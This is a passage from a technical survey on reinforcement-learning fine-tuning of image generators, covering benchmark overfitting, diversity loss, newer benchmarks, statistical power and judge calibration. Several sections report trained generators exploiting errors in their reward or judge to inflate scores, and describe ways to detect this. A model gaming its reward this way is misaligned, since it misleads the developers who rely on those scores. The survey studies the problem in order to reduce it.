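Ye and colleagues tested DDRL with the text reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using pictures from the original model as the fixed collection. Text accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845, but DDRL beat Flow-GRPO by 22 percentage points in blind human votes. DDRL's PickScore and ImageReward stayed at about the original model's level, while Flow-GRPO's fell. The reported votes on images don't include a comparison with the original model, so we know that DDRL does less damage than Flow-GRPO but not whether people prefer its pictures to the original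 model's. The evidence on video is stronger, because the voters, fifteen researchers, favoured DDRL over the original model in all eight settings.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of pictures. It picks those ranked much higher by the training reward than by two other models, ImageReward and the Aesthetic score, since such a mismatch may mean that the generator is exploiting an error in that reward. The method also updates the reference model during training, so the penalty doesn't preserve the generator's original weaknesses, and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows the results of training on GenEval's reward for 2,000 steps.

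| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, light penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

GARDO avoids most of the damage at a GenEval score of 0.95. Its gains on ImageReward and diversity are weaker evidence of improvement, because it uses ImageReward to help choose which pictures to penalise, and the diversity measure relies on the same kind of image features as the extra credit it gives. On PickScore and HPSv3, which it doesn't use, GARDO scores slightly below the original model.

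The run with a light penalty on every picture beat the original on all three preference measures, but reached only 0.81 on GenEval. It also left out GRPO's division by the spread within each group, and He and colleagues found that this omission alone reduces hacking. A team that cares mainly about open-ended prompts might reasonably prefer this simpler method despite its lower benchmark score.

But a heavier penalty can block useful learning. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. The original model almost never succeeded. Models trained with GRPO drew the right number 9% of the time with a penalty of 0.04 and 28% without a penalty, while those trained with GARDO did so 38% of the time.

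Two other methods adjust the size of each update or the strength of the penalty. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changes the clipping that limits how far one batch can move the model. They report that, at a similar training reward, a separate quality score stays stable with their method but falls with Flow-GRPO. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adds an adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT and finds fewer white backgrounds at a high reward. Such backgrounds fit the tendency of rule-based rewards to simplify scenes.

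Passaro and colleagues tackle the loss of variety directly with a method called DFR. One version adds the following term to each picture's advantage:

$$r_{\text{DFR}}(x) = \text{average distance from } x \text{ to the model's other pictures} - \text{average distance from } x \text{ to the original model's pictures}$$

The first part discourages near-copies, and the second discourages pictures unlike anything the original model would make. Another version only rewards pictures for differing from one another. At a GenEval score of 0.95, that version raised diversity on GenEval prompts to 0.218, compared with 0.184 for the best run with only the KL penalty, but this was still well below the original model's level. After training on text, it fully restored diversity on DrawBench, to 0.281 compared with the original model's 0.274. ImageReward and PickScore were about the same as in the runs with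 only the KL penalty, so the added diversity did not obviously reduce quality.

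## Which tests expose overfitting to a benchmark?

A model can get a high benchmark score through skill, but also through lucky seeds, familiar wording, familiar objects or images that happen to suit the detector. No single test separates all of these causes. An evaluator can change the seeds, wording, objects and detector one at a time and measure how much of the trained model's lead over the original model remains after each change. The lead is more informative than the score because a harder test lowers both models' scores. Only blind human comparisons on open-ended prompts can show whether the trained model is a better image generator in general.

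### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows made-up results for a hypothetical model trained on GenEval's reward. Each test down to "different judge" makes a single change to the standard benchmark.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| New seeds | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| New objects | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
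| New templates | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Different judge, same pictures | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Open-ended prompts, AI judge | – | Wins 56% | – |
| Open-ended prompts, people | – | Wins 48% | – |

**New seeds** give new pictures for the same prompts. A large drop in the score would mean that it was partly luck, which can happen when developers score many checkpoints on one seed and keep the best. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses one picture per prompt to score checkpoints during training, but four to score finished models, three of them from new seeds. The invented model loses only 0.01, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its score. This test can't reveal overfitting to the wording, objects or detector, because those haven't changed.

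**Reworded prompts** cut the lead by about a third, so part of the gain depends on GenEval's phrasing. In *PromptRL*'s test of real models, about half the lead remained. A drop alone doesn't show whether the model counts worse without the original phrasing, or counts just as well but draws objects in a way that is harder for the detector to recognize.

On prompts with **new objects**, the trained model keeps most of its lead over the original model. If the lead had collapsed, the trained model would probably have learned to arrange only particular objects. The original model's score serves as a control. If it also falls, the new objects are harder to draw or detect, regardless of training.

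**New templates** test whether the skill carries over to a different kind of prompt. *DeFlowCritic* (2026), for example, trains on GenEval prompts but reports its main results on GenEval 2 and T2I-CompBench++, neither of which was used in training. The size of a gain on new templates is hard to interpret because they often contain more requirements. Suppose training raises the chance of meeting any one requirement from 80% to 90%. A picture with two requirements then passes 81% of the time instead of 64%, a gain of 17 points. With eight requirements the gain is 26 points, and with twenty it is 11, although the improvement in skill is the same. *DraCo* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model sketch a draft and then correct it, which gained 8% on GenEval and 3% on the harder GenEval++. That difference alone isn't evidence of overfitting. A fairer comparison uses prompts with equal numbers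 of requirements.

**A different judge** needs no new pictures, so this is the cheapest test after new seeds. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of correct pictures and a share $b$ of wrong ones, whichever model drew them, it shows a true lead of $p_2 - p_1$ as

$$s_2 - s_1 = (a-b)(p_2-p_1)$$

An inaccurate judge therefore shrinks every lead, and the drop from 0.33 to 0.23 might only mean that the new judge is worse. People can check this by judging a sample of the pictures themselves. If the new judge turns out to be more accurate, the lead should have grown, so at least one judge must have different error rates on the two models' pictures, probably the detector used in training. The sample has to be drawn from all the pictures by both models, passes as well as failures, whereas Mun and colleagues rechecked only GenEval's failures.

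**Open-ended prompts** test whether the gain matters outside the benchmark's skills. A win rate near 50% may mean that the skill didn't carry over, or that better counting came with worse lighting. Separate questions about looks and match to the prompt can help distinguish these cases.

**People** then judge the same open-ended pictures. In the invented case, they don't share the AI judge's mild preference for the trained model, so the judge probably overrates something in that model's pictures. Real results are often more consistent. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a checklist and PickScore together, then collected 1,899 human votes comparing it with six alternatives. People and Gemini 3 Flash favoured the same side in all six comparisons, and people preferred the trained model to the original 55.9% of the time. *Visual Generation in the New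 Era* (2026), a survey, warns that public votes can hide systematic weaknesses because of the mix of prompts users submit.

The invented model has learned to count and place objects, since a good part of its lead remains with new objects, new templates and a new judge. The reported lead of 0.33 overstates that skill. Rewording the prompts removes 0.12 of it and the new judge removes 0.10, but these losses may overlap, so subtracting both could count the same loss twice. Using the new judge to score pictures made from the reworded prompts would measure the overlap. The developers could fairly claim that the model is better at counting and placing objects, but not that it is a better image generator overall.

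### Checkpoints, matched comparisons and variety

Testing only the finished model can miss an early peak. Evaluators should score every saved checkpoint on both the target benchmark and open-ended prompts, and plot the two scores together. Overfitting shows up where the target score keeps rising while the open-ended score stays level or falls. A single dip is weak evidence of overfitting, because scores can also fluctuate in ordinary training. Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024) tracked a model through ordinary training in *EvalGIM*, a software library for such plots. The model's match to prompts rose steadily and then levelled off, but the automatic measures of quality and diversity fluctuated.

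The curves can also show that a trade-off is avoidable. When Ban and colleagues trained Flux.1-dev on their checklist alone for 1,250 steps, the checklist score rose by 6.8% and PickScore fell by 2.5%. Training on both raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Developers who use such curves to pick a checkpoint need fresh prompts for the final test, because they chose the checkpoint based on its scores on the old ones.

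Comparing two methods after the same number of steps can mislead, since a slow method may look safe only because it has barely changed the model. Evaluators can instead compare the methods at the same benchmark score, as Passaro and colleagues did for diversity at a GenEval score of 0.95. If the methods never reach the same score, evaluators can compare them at the same distance from the original model, measured by the KL penalty. The better method shows more open-ended improvement at the same distance. This control is weaker because the measured distance can stay stable while the output visibly changes, as when Ye and colleagues saw textures spread across their videos.

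Variety needs a measure of its own. Like Passaro and colleagues, *OneIG-Bench* (2025) uses DreamSim to average the differences between all pairs of the $m$ pictures for a prompt:

$$D = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\text{sim}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\text{sim}_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$. Three pictures with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a $D$ of 0.2. The benchmark then averages $D$ over prompts.

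Miscounting also adds variety, so it makes sense to calculate $D$ from correct pictures only. The formula also doesn't detect a style shared by every picture, such as dark lighting, because dark pictures can still differ from each other. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses a vision-language model to look for visual styles that the prompt didn't request. The model answers four yes/no questions about each test picture.

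### What the newer benchmarks can reveal

Several recent benchmarks test far more than GenEval does. They differ most in where the prompts come from and what marks the pictures.

UniGenBench, by Wang and colleagues, relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the questions and the marking, so that model's blind spots can affect both. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, object to this kind of reliance on one AI model. They trained their own judge on pictures labelled by 80 art-school graduates, and its ranking of 18 image models correlated with experts' rankings at 0.90 to 0.92. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, pair a checklist with a judge that reviews the whole picture, since a picture can meet every item on a list and still look wrong. GenEval++, used in *Echo-4o* (2025), has prompts that each combine skills tested in GenEval.

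*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) goes furthest in requiring the judge to give evidence for its answers. For a prompt that requests 23 dice adding up to 131, a vision-language model draws a box around each die and reads its number, and a fixed program counts the dice and adds the numbers. On 117 questions that need such evidence, agreement with people was 91.5%, compared with 68.4% when the same model answered the question directly. The method needs about 60 model calls per picture.

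| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Best suited to finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 600, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Which of 27 kinds of requirement changed |
| OneIG-Bench | 1,120 in English, mostly from real users, then reworded | Separate models for content, text, style and variety | Lost variety or style |
| GenEval++ | Combinations of colour, number, position and size | Vision-language model | Skills that fail in combination |
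| Qwen-Image-Bench | 1,000, drafted by AI and reviewed by artists | Model trained on over 130,000 expert-labelled pictures | Flaws in anatomy, physics and design |
| WeGenBench | 4,000, half Chinese and half English | Checklist and whole-picture review | The difficulty at which gains stop |
| Arena-T2I Hard | 310 long requests from real users | Checklist of about 30 questions per prompt | Neglected details |
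| GenOlympiad | 801, written by researchers with AI | Marked-up evidence and a fixed program | The limits of the strongest models |

Tests of style and simple prompts no longer distinguish between the best models. GPT-4o scored 99.0 for style on UniGenBench but 83.8 for logical reasoning. The top system on Arena-T2I Hard met 85.5% of that test's requirements, but 97.0% of those on DPG-Bench, an older test with shorter prompts.

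Anatomy and physics remain hard for image models. Qwen-Image-Bench gives 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellence, and no model averaged more than 20.9 for anatomy or 31.9 for physical logic. Since a pass earns at least 60, at most 35% of any model's images can have passed on anatomy. Physics scores were also low on GenOlympiad, which uses a different judge. Its strict score is the percentage of tasks with every hard requirement met. Nano Banana Pro led the image models with 23.9 overall, but none exceeded 13.8 on physical consistency.

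GenOlympiad is hard partly because models must work out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks that need a calculation, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial reasoning. Even on a benchmark this hard, accuracy doesn't guarantee attractive pictures. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code, scored 40.5 and beat every image model, but an AI judge rated its pictures 4.61 out of ten for looks, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's.

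A benchmark on which the original model scores somewhere in the middle can show both gains and losses from training. A harder benchmark can be worse at detecting overfitting because the score has little room to fall. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the base model in much of this research, has a strict score of only 1.0 on GenOlympiad. Hu and colleagues leave out tasks when the judge can't mark the evidence, which happens more often with weaker models. Two models should therefore be compared on the tasks that both have scores for.

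### Why a new benchmark is a temporary remedy

GenEval 2 appeared in December 2025 and was in use as a training reward by September 2026. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) used GenEval 2's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, with the same judge model. The method in *CAST* computes a separate advantage for each requirement and applies it mainly to the part of the picture where the judge finds evidence for that requirement. The table compares this method with ordinary Flow-GRPO. Each run used 2,048 training pictures.

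| Training | FLUX.2-dev: GenEval 2 | FLUX.2-dev: Qwen-Image-Bench | Qwen-Image-2512: GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image-2512: Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| Flow-GRPO, preference reward | 81.9 | 53.3 | 77.9 | 50.1 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval 2 reward | 84.5 | 52.7 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 53.4 | 80.8 | 51.3 |

(These GenEval 2 scores seem to average over single requirements, so they aren't comparable with the whole-picture scores given earlier.)

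With Flow-GRPO, the GenEval 2 reward raised the GenEval 2 score by about 1.5 points but did not change the Qwen-Image-Bench score. CAST gained 2.8 points on GenEval 2 and 0.6 on Qwen-Image-Bench, a small improvement but fairly consistent across both models. The gap between gains on the rewarded benchmark and gains on another benchmark had reappeared within a year. Qwen-Image-Bench may also be overfitted, since Li and colleagues have released its prompts and judge and recommend it as "a trustworthy optimization signal".

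Hiding the test prompts would have done little to prevent overfitting to GenEval, because training and testing shared the templates and the detector. Hiding the judge would help more. But secrecy means that the organisers must mark every model themselves and outsiders can't look for faulty prompts or a biased judge. Test prompts also can't be hidden from the operators of commercial models, who see every prompt sent to them.

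Replacing the prompts regularly keeps them fresh without requiring permanent secrecy. The prompts in Arena-T2I Hard come from January to March 2026, and its organisers could repeat the selection every few months. However, scores from different editions would be hard to compare. When Ban and colleagues had a second language model write new checklists for the same 310 prompts, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, though none moved by more than one rank. Organisers would therefore have to retest older models on each edition, including models their developers may have withdrawn, and pay people to recheck the judge.

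Software can also generate new tasks on demand, as it does for VVRBench. This takes little effort and prevents models from memorising particular prompts, but developers can use the same generator for training. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026), for example, used GenEval's official code to make 800 training prompts. People also have to add new kinds of task from time to time to keep the generator informative. It can't produce tasks that its rules don't cover, such as making a convincing film poster.

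A sensible compromise is to use a public benchmark for everyday development and a small, changing set of real users' prompts for final claims. The images generated from the final set should be scored by people, or at least by a judge that none of the models trained on.

### What papers should disclose

Overlap between training and testing is acceptable if readers can see it. *DualHeads* (2026) shows it clearly by naming the source of its GenEval training prompts, the detector, the confidence thresholds and the model that checks colours, and by distinguishing the training reward, which gives partial credit, from the strict test score. Papers should also state whether they removed test prompts and whether the reward includes the benchmark's own pass mark. In *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, a picture earns a bonus of 0.5 for passing GenEval's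 official test, so the model's GenEval score partly measures the reward it was trained on.

It also helps when papers label which benchmarks overlap with their training data. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) takes its training prompts from UniGenBench++ and calls that benchmark "in-domain", while it calls GenEval and T2I-CompBench "out-of-domain". Yu and Lu state that their training and tests share only the scoring method and the judge model. This is commendably clear, although sharing the judge is a large overlap for GenEval 2. They also report choosing checkpoints on 256 separate prompts, another detail every paper should give.

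A paper that uses software to rewrite prompts should name the software, report scores with and without it, and test the original model on the same rewritten prompts. The choice of rewriter can matter more than the training. On GenOlympiad, rewriting the prompts with PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for that task, left GPT-Image-2.5's score at 15.1, while rewriting them with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the score.

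## How many images and judgments does a sound comparison need?

GenEval's 553 prompts are too few to reliably distinguish a score of 0.95 from one of 0.97, and a human study needs about 780 independent votes to detect a true win rate of 55%. Many of the gaps papers report are no larger than these. More images and votes reduce random error, but they don't correct for a biased judge, a checkpoint that scored well by chance, or an unusual training run.

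### The margin around a benchmark score

Suppose a model makes one picture for each GenEval prompt and 95% of them pass. With other prompts from the same templates, or other random seeds, the score would come out slightly different. If the results are independent, the typical size of this fluctuation, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{553}} \approx 0.0093$$

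The 95% margin for a score of 0.95 is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.8 points either way. A rival that scores 0.97 has a margin of 1.4 points. The gap between the models is 2.0 points, with a margin of 2.3 because both scores are uncertain. The rival may be better, but the two could be equally good.

A symmetric margin of error is slightly wrong near 100%, where a score has more room to fall than to rise. *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses a Wilson interval for GenEval, which extends further below a high score than above it. For a score of 95%, the interval runs from 92.9% to 96.5%.

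GenEval's standard procedure makes four pictures per prompt, which helps less than one might expect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to language-model tests whose formulas work equally well for pictures, splits the error into two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much the true pass rate varies between prompts, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is how much results vary between pictures for the same prompt, and $K$ is the number of pictures per prompt. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the seed part.

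Say a model always passes on 90% of the prompts and passes half the time on the other 10%. Its margin is 1.8 points with one picture per prompt, 1.4 with four, and 1.3 with any number. Treating the 2,212 pictures as independent would give 0.9, which is too small. (An evaluator who cares only about these exact 553 prompts can ignore the prompt part, but most claims are about counting or colouring in general.)

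Testing two models on the same prompts often helps more. Prompts that both models pass, or both fail, say nothing about which is better, so only the others matter. Suppose only the 0.97 model passes on 3% of prompts, and only the 0.95 model on 1%. The margin on the gap is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 + 0.01 - 0.02^2}{553}} \approx 0.017$$

The gap is now 2.0 points with a margin of 1.7, so the gap is just distinguishable from zero. Readers can't do this calculation from the two overall scores alone, so papers need to publish the result for each prompt.

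Even with shared prompts, a study of this size would detect a true gap of 2 points only about two thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target for statistical power, would require about 780 prompts with one picture each. Under the less favourable assumptions in Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 points requires 969 questions.

Averaging over task types changes the margin too. GenEval's overall score gives six tasks equal weight, so its standard error is

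$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_6^2}$$

For Flow-GRPO's task scores, with one picture per prompt, this gives a margin of 1.7 points instead of 1.8. The individual task scores are far less certain. Attribute binding, at 0.86 on 100 prompts, has a margin of 6.8 points, so a 3-point gain on that task alone is weak evidence of improvement.

Testing more measures makes a false positive more likely. If training changed nothing and a paper tested ten independent measures, there would be a 40% chance that at least one showed a "significant" change. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this by counting every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

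None of these margins accounts for bias in the judge. If a detector rejects 15% of correct pictures, a flawless model would still score 15 points too low after a million pictures, even though the margin would be less than 0.1 points.

### How many votes a human study needs

For human comparisons, the number of independent votes needed to distinguish a true win rate $p$ from an even split, with 80% power, is

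$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving one model's lead over another roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. One vote on each of DrawBench's 200 prompts would detect a true 55% win rate only about 29% of the time, so a null result from such a study is weak evidence that two models are equal. The shape-training study had 40 prompts per set, which is why it could establish a 75% win rate on DrawBench but not one of 57.5%.

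The votes have to be independent, and repeated votes on one prompt aren't. If one model happens to draw a hideous film poster, thirty people will reject it, but they have all judged the same accident. With $N$ votes in total, $m$ votes per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between votes on the same prompt, the study is worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Thirty people voting on 20 prompts produce 600 votes, but if $\rho$ is 0.2 these are worth only 88. Recruiting more people could never raise that above 100, because the limit is the number of prompts divided by $\rho$.

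A large number of human checks can provide much less information than the total suggests if checks on the same prompt are correlated. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports 22,500 checks, from ten experts who each made about five checks per picture on three pictures for each of 150 prompts. If the correlation between checks on the same prompt were just 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 1,400 independent checks.

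A few votes per prompt are still useful, since one person can misread a prompt or click the wrong side. With three votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same prompt, about 420 prompts and 1,250 votes give the same precision as 780 independent votes. To estimate a margin of error that accounts for this correlation, the evaluator can repeatedly draw whole prompts at random, with all their votes, and measure how much the win rate varies. *UniGenBench++* (2025) does this for its model rankings and also preserves the pairing by keeping all ten models' outputs for a prompt together.

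### Designing the study

Evaluators should fix the prompts, the seeds and the number of votes before anyone sees the pictures. Otherwise they can drop prompts on which their model does badly, or stop collecting votes as soon as it leads. Participants shouldn't know which model made which picture, and software should randomise which picture appears on the left for each vote, since some people favour one side.

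*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a study of pictures composed by text-only language models, is a good example. A script chose 350 pairs in advance, and both annotators saw all of them, with the order and sides random for each annotator. Fifteen pairs included a blank canvas to check that the annotators were paying attention.

A study should ask participants separately which image better matches the prompt, which has higher visual quality, and which they prefer overall. The overall question is still necessary because only the participants can decide whether better dusk light makes up for an extra bank robber. *Alchemist* (2025) divides quality into separate questions about aesthetics, complexity and defects, and takes the majority of three votes on each question.

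A paper should state how it counts ties in a win rate. Suppose 100 votes split into 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties. The win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win, 60% if the evaluator drops them, and 30% if only outright wins count. The paper should also report the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply their own rule.

The format of a question can matter as much as the number of people answering it. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six annotators judge pictures in several ways. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the annotators agreed, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

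| What people judged | Simpler format | Agreement | More specific format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | Painting over the flawed areas | 0.82 |
| Lettering | Correct or not | 0.63 | Marking each word | 0.89 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes, no or unsure | 0.47 | Rating beside reference pictures | 0.64 |

Without reference pictures, annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time on questions about landmarks, styles and named things. Someone who has never seen a 1970s print can't say whether the grain in the film poster looks right, and asking more such people won't help. The results stabilised at 30 prompts and, with the better formats, about four annotators. That sample is large enough to choose between question formats, but far too small to detect a slight difference between image models.

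### What two real panels can support

PCPO (Lee and Ye, 2025) modifies DanceGRPO by changing how much each denoising step counts in training. It raises the reward faster than DanceGRPO, so comparing the two at equal training time would be misleading. Lee and Ye therefore compared their FLUX model after 120 rounds of training with two DanceGRPO checkpoints, one with a lower reward (180 rounds) and one with a higher reward (240 rounds).

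In every category, people preferred PCPO's pictures to those from both DanceGRPO checkpoints. If DanceGRPO's quality changes steadily between the two checkpoints, people would also prefer PCPO's pictures at an equal reward. This is a neat design that takes less work than searching for checkpoints whose rewards match exactly.

The images came from 45 prompts with ten seeds each, and raters gave 297 responses for one comparison and 332 for the other. If the responses were independent, the margins of error would be 5 to 6 percentage points. If responses on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the margins would be about 8 points, so the study could establish a clear preference but not a slight one. Raters never compared PCPO with the original FLUX model, so the study shows that PCPO is a better way to train on this reward than DanceGRPO, but not that the training improved the model.

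The August 2026 panel was smaller. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight evaluators judge randomly generated images for 30 prompts, without knowing which method had made them. The paper's new method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%.

If each evaluator chose once per prompt, the panel made 240 choices. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between choices on the same prompt, these carry about as much information as 100 independent choices. The new method's 22-point lead over GRPO-Guard would then have a margin of error of 17 points. If everyone had agreed on every prompt, there would be only 30 independent results, and the margin would grow to 31 points. The panel is reasonable evidence that these eight people noticed a large difference in favour of the new method. It doesn't establish whether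 GRPO-Guard beats DiffusionNFT, and eight people can't represent users in general. The shares also combine visual quality, match to the prompt and aesthetic preference, so they don't show which of these accounts for the new method's advantage.

### Calibrating an AI judge

An AI judge can make thousands of judgments, but some of its errors are systematic. It may favour whichever picture comes first, which evaluators can offset by having it judge each pair in both orders. Judges that answer questions about a picture also tend to answer yes, according to earlier work cited in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026). As a result, they accept some incorrect pictures, which inflates the scores of weak models most.

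How a judge model is questioned also affects how closely its scores match human ratings. Chen and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of 800 pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings when each score was the model's probability of answering "yes" to one question about the whole prompt. The correlation was 0.66 when the model wrote and answered its own list of questions.

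Published agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, one AI judge matched people on 82.4% of pairs, but that figure covers only the 74 pairs on which both annotators agreed and the judge scored the two pictures differently. Ghosh and colleagues report that GenEval's detector agreed with people on 91% of the pictures on which all five annotators agreed, compared with 83% of all pictures.

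A better approach is to measure the judge's errors on a random sample that people have labelled, and then correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical testing. It rearranges the formula used earlier for GenEval, where the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct pictures and $b$ of wrong ones. A score of $s$ then implies that the share of correct pictures is

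$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a judge scores the original model at 0.80 and the trained model at 0.88. Human labels give $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.20$ for the original model's pictures, but $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.40$ for the trained model's, perhaps because training has exploited the judge's errors. The corrected scores are 0.857 and 0.873, so the lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.6. Using the original model's error rates for both would inflate the lead to 11.4 points, which is worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this difference between models as the main risk of sharing one calibration. After reinforcement learning against a similar judge, each model needs its own sample of human-labeled pictures.

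The correction has a cost, because $a$ and $b$ are themselves estimates. If people labelled $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong pictures, and the judge scored $n$ others, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{(a-b)^2}\left(\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0}\right)$$

With 400 labelled pictures and 2,000 judged pictures per model, the corrected lead of 1.6 points has a margin of error of about 7.4 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 4.7, so using this judge does not make the estimate more precise. A judge with $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.05$ would be worth using because it would cut the margin on the trained model's score from 3.3 points to 2.3. The same method works for comparisons between two models if "correct" means that people preferred the trained model's picture.

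### Lucky checkpoints and lucky runs

Picking the highest-scoring of several checkpoints inflates the reported score, and the inflation grows with the number of checkpoints. If the checkpoints are all as good as the model described above, which passes half the time on a tenth of the prompts, then with one image per prompt the best of five will score about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of twenty about 1.3 points too high. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint with new seeds removes the inflation due to lucky seeds, but only new prompts also remove any advantage it has on the prompts used to choose it.

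Training also involves chance, because each run draws different prompts and noise. For a claim about a training method, each run counts as one observation, however many images it produces. In the August 2026 study, Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with three random seeds per method. Their method averaged a PickScore of 23.56 and DiffusionNFT averaged 23.22, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the gap of 0.34 is clearly not due to chance.

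That spread is tiny compared with the 0.22 difference between papers' PickScores for the same untrained model. Test settings can evidently matter far more than the training seed, at least for this reward. But PickScore was also the training reward, and runs with similar PickScores may still differ in how much people like their images. If three runs per method are not feasible, a paper can at least state that its result comes from one.

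### What to report

- **Sample:** the number of prompts, pictures per prompt, people and votes per prompt
- **Uncertainty:** a 95% interval for each gap, calculated by prompt, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect
- **Raw results:** the score or votes for each prompt, with wins, losses and ties listed separately
- **Human study:** the exact questions, who answered them, and how the study hid the models' identities and randomised sides
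- **AI judge:** its name and instructions, and its error rates on human-labelled pictures from each model
- **Selection:** how many checkpoints the developers compared, and on which prompts
- **Training runs:** the number of runs and the spread between them
- **Everything tested:** all measures and comparisons, including those that showed no gain
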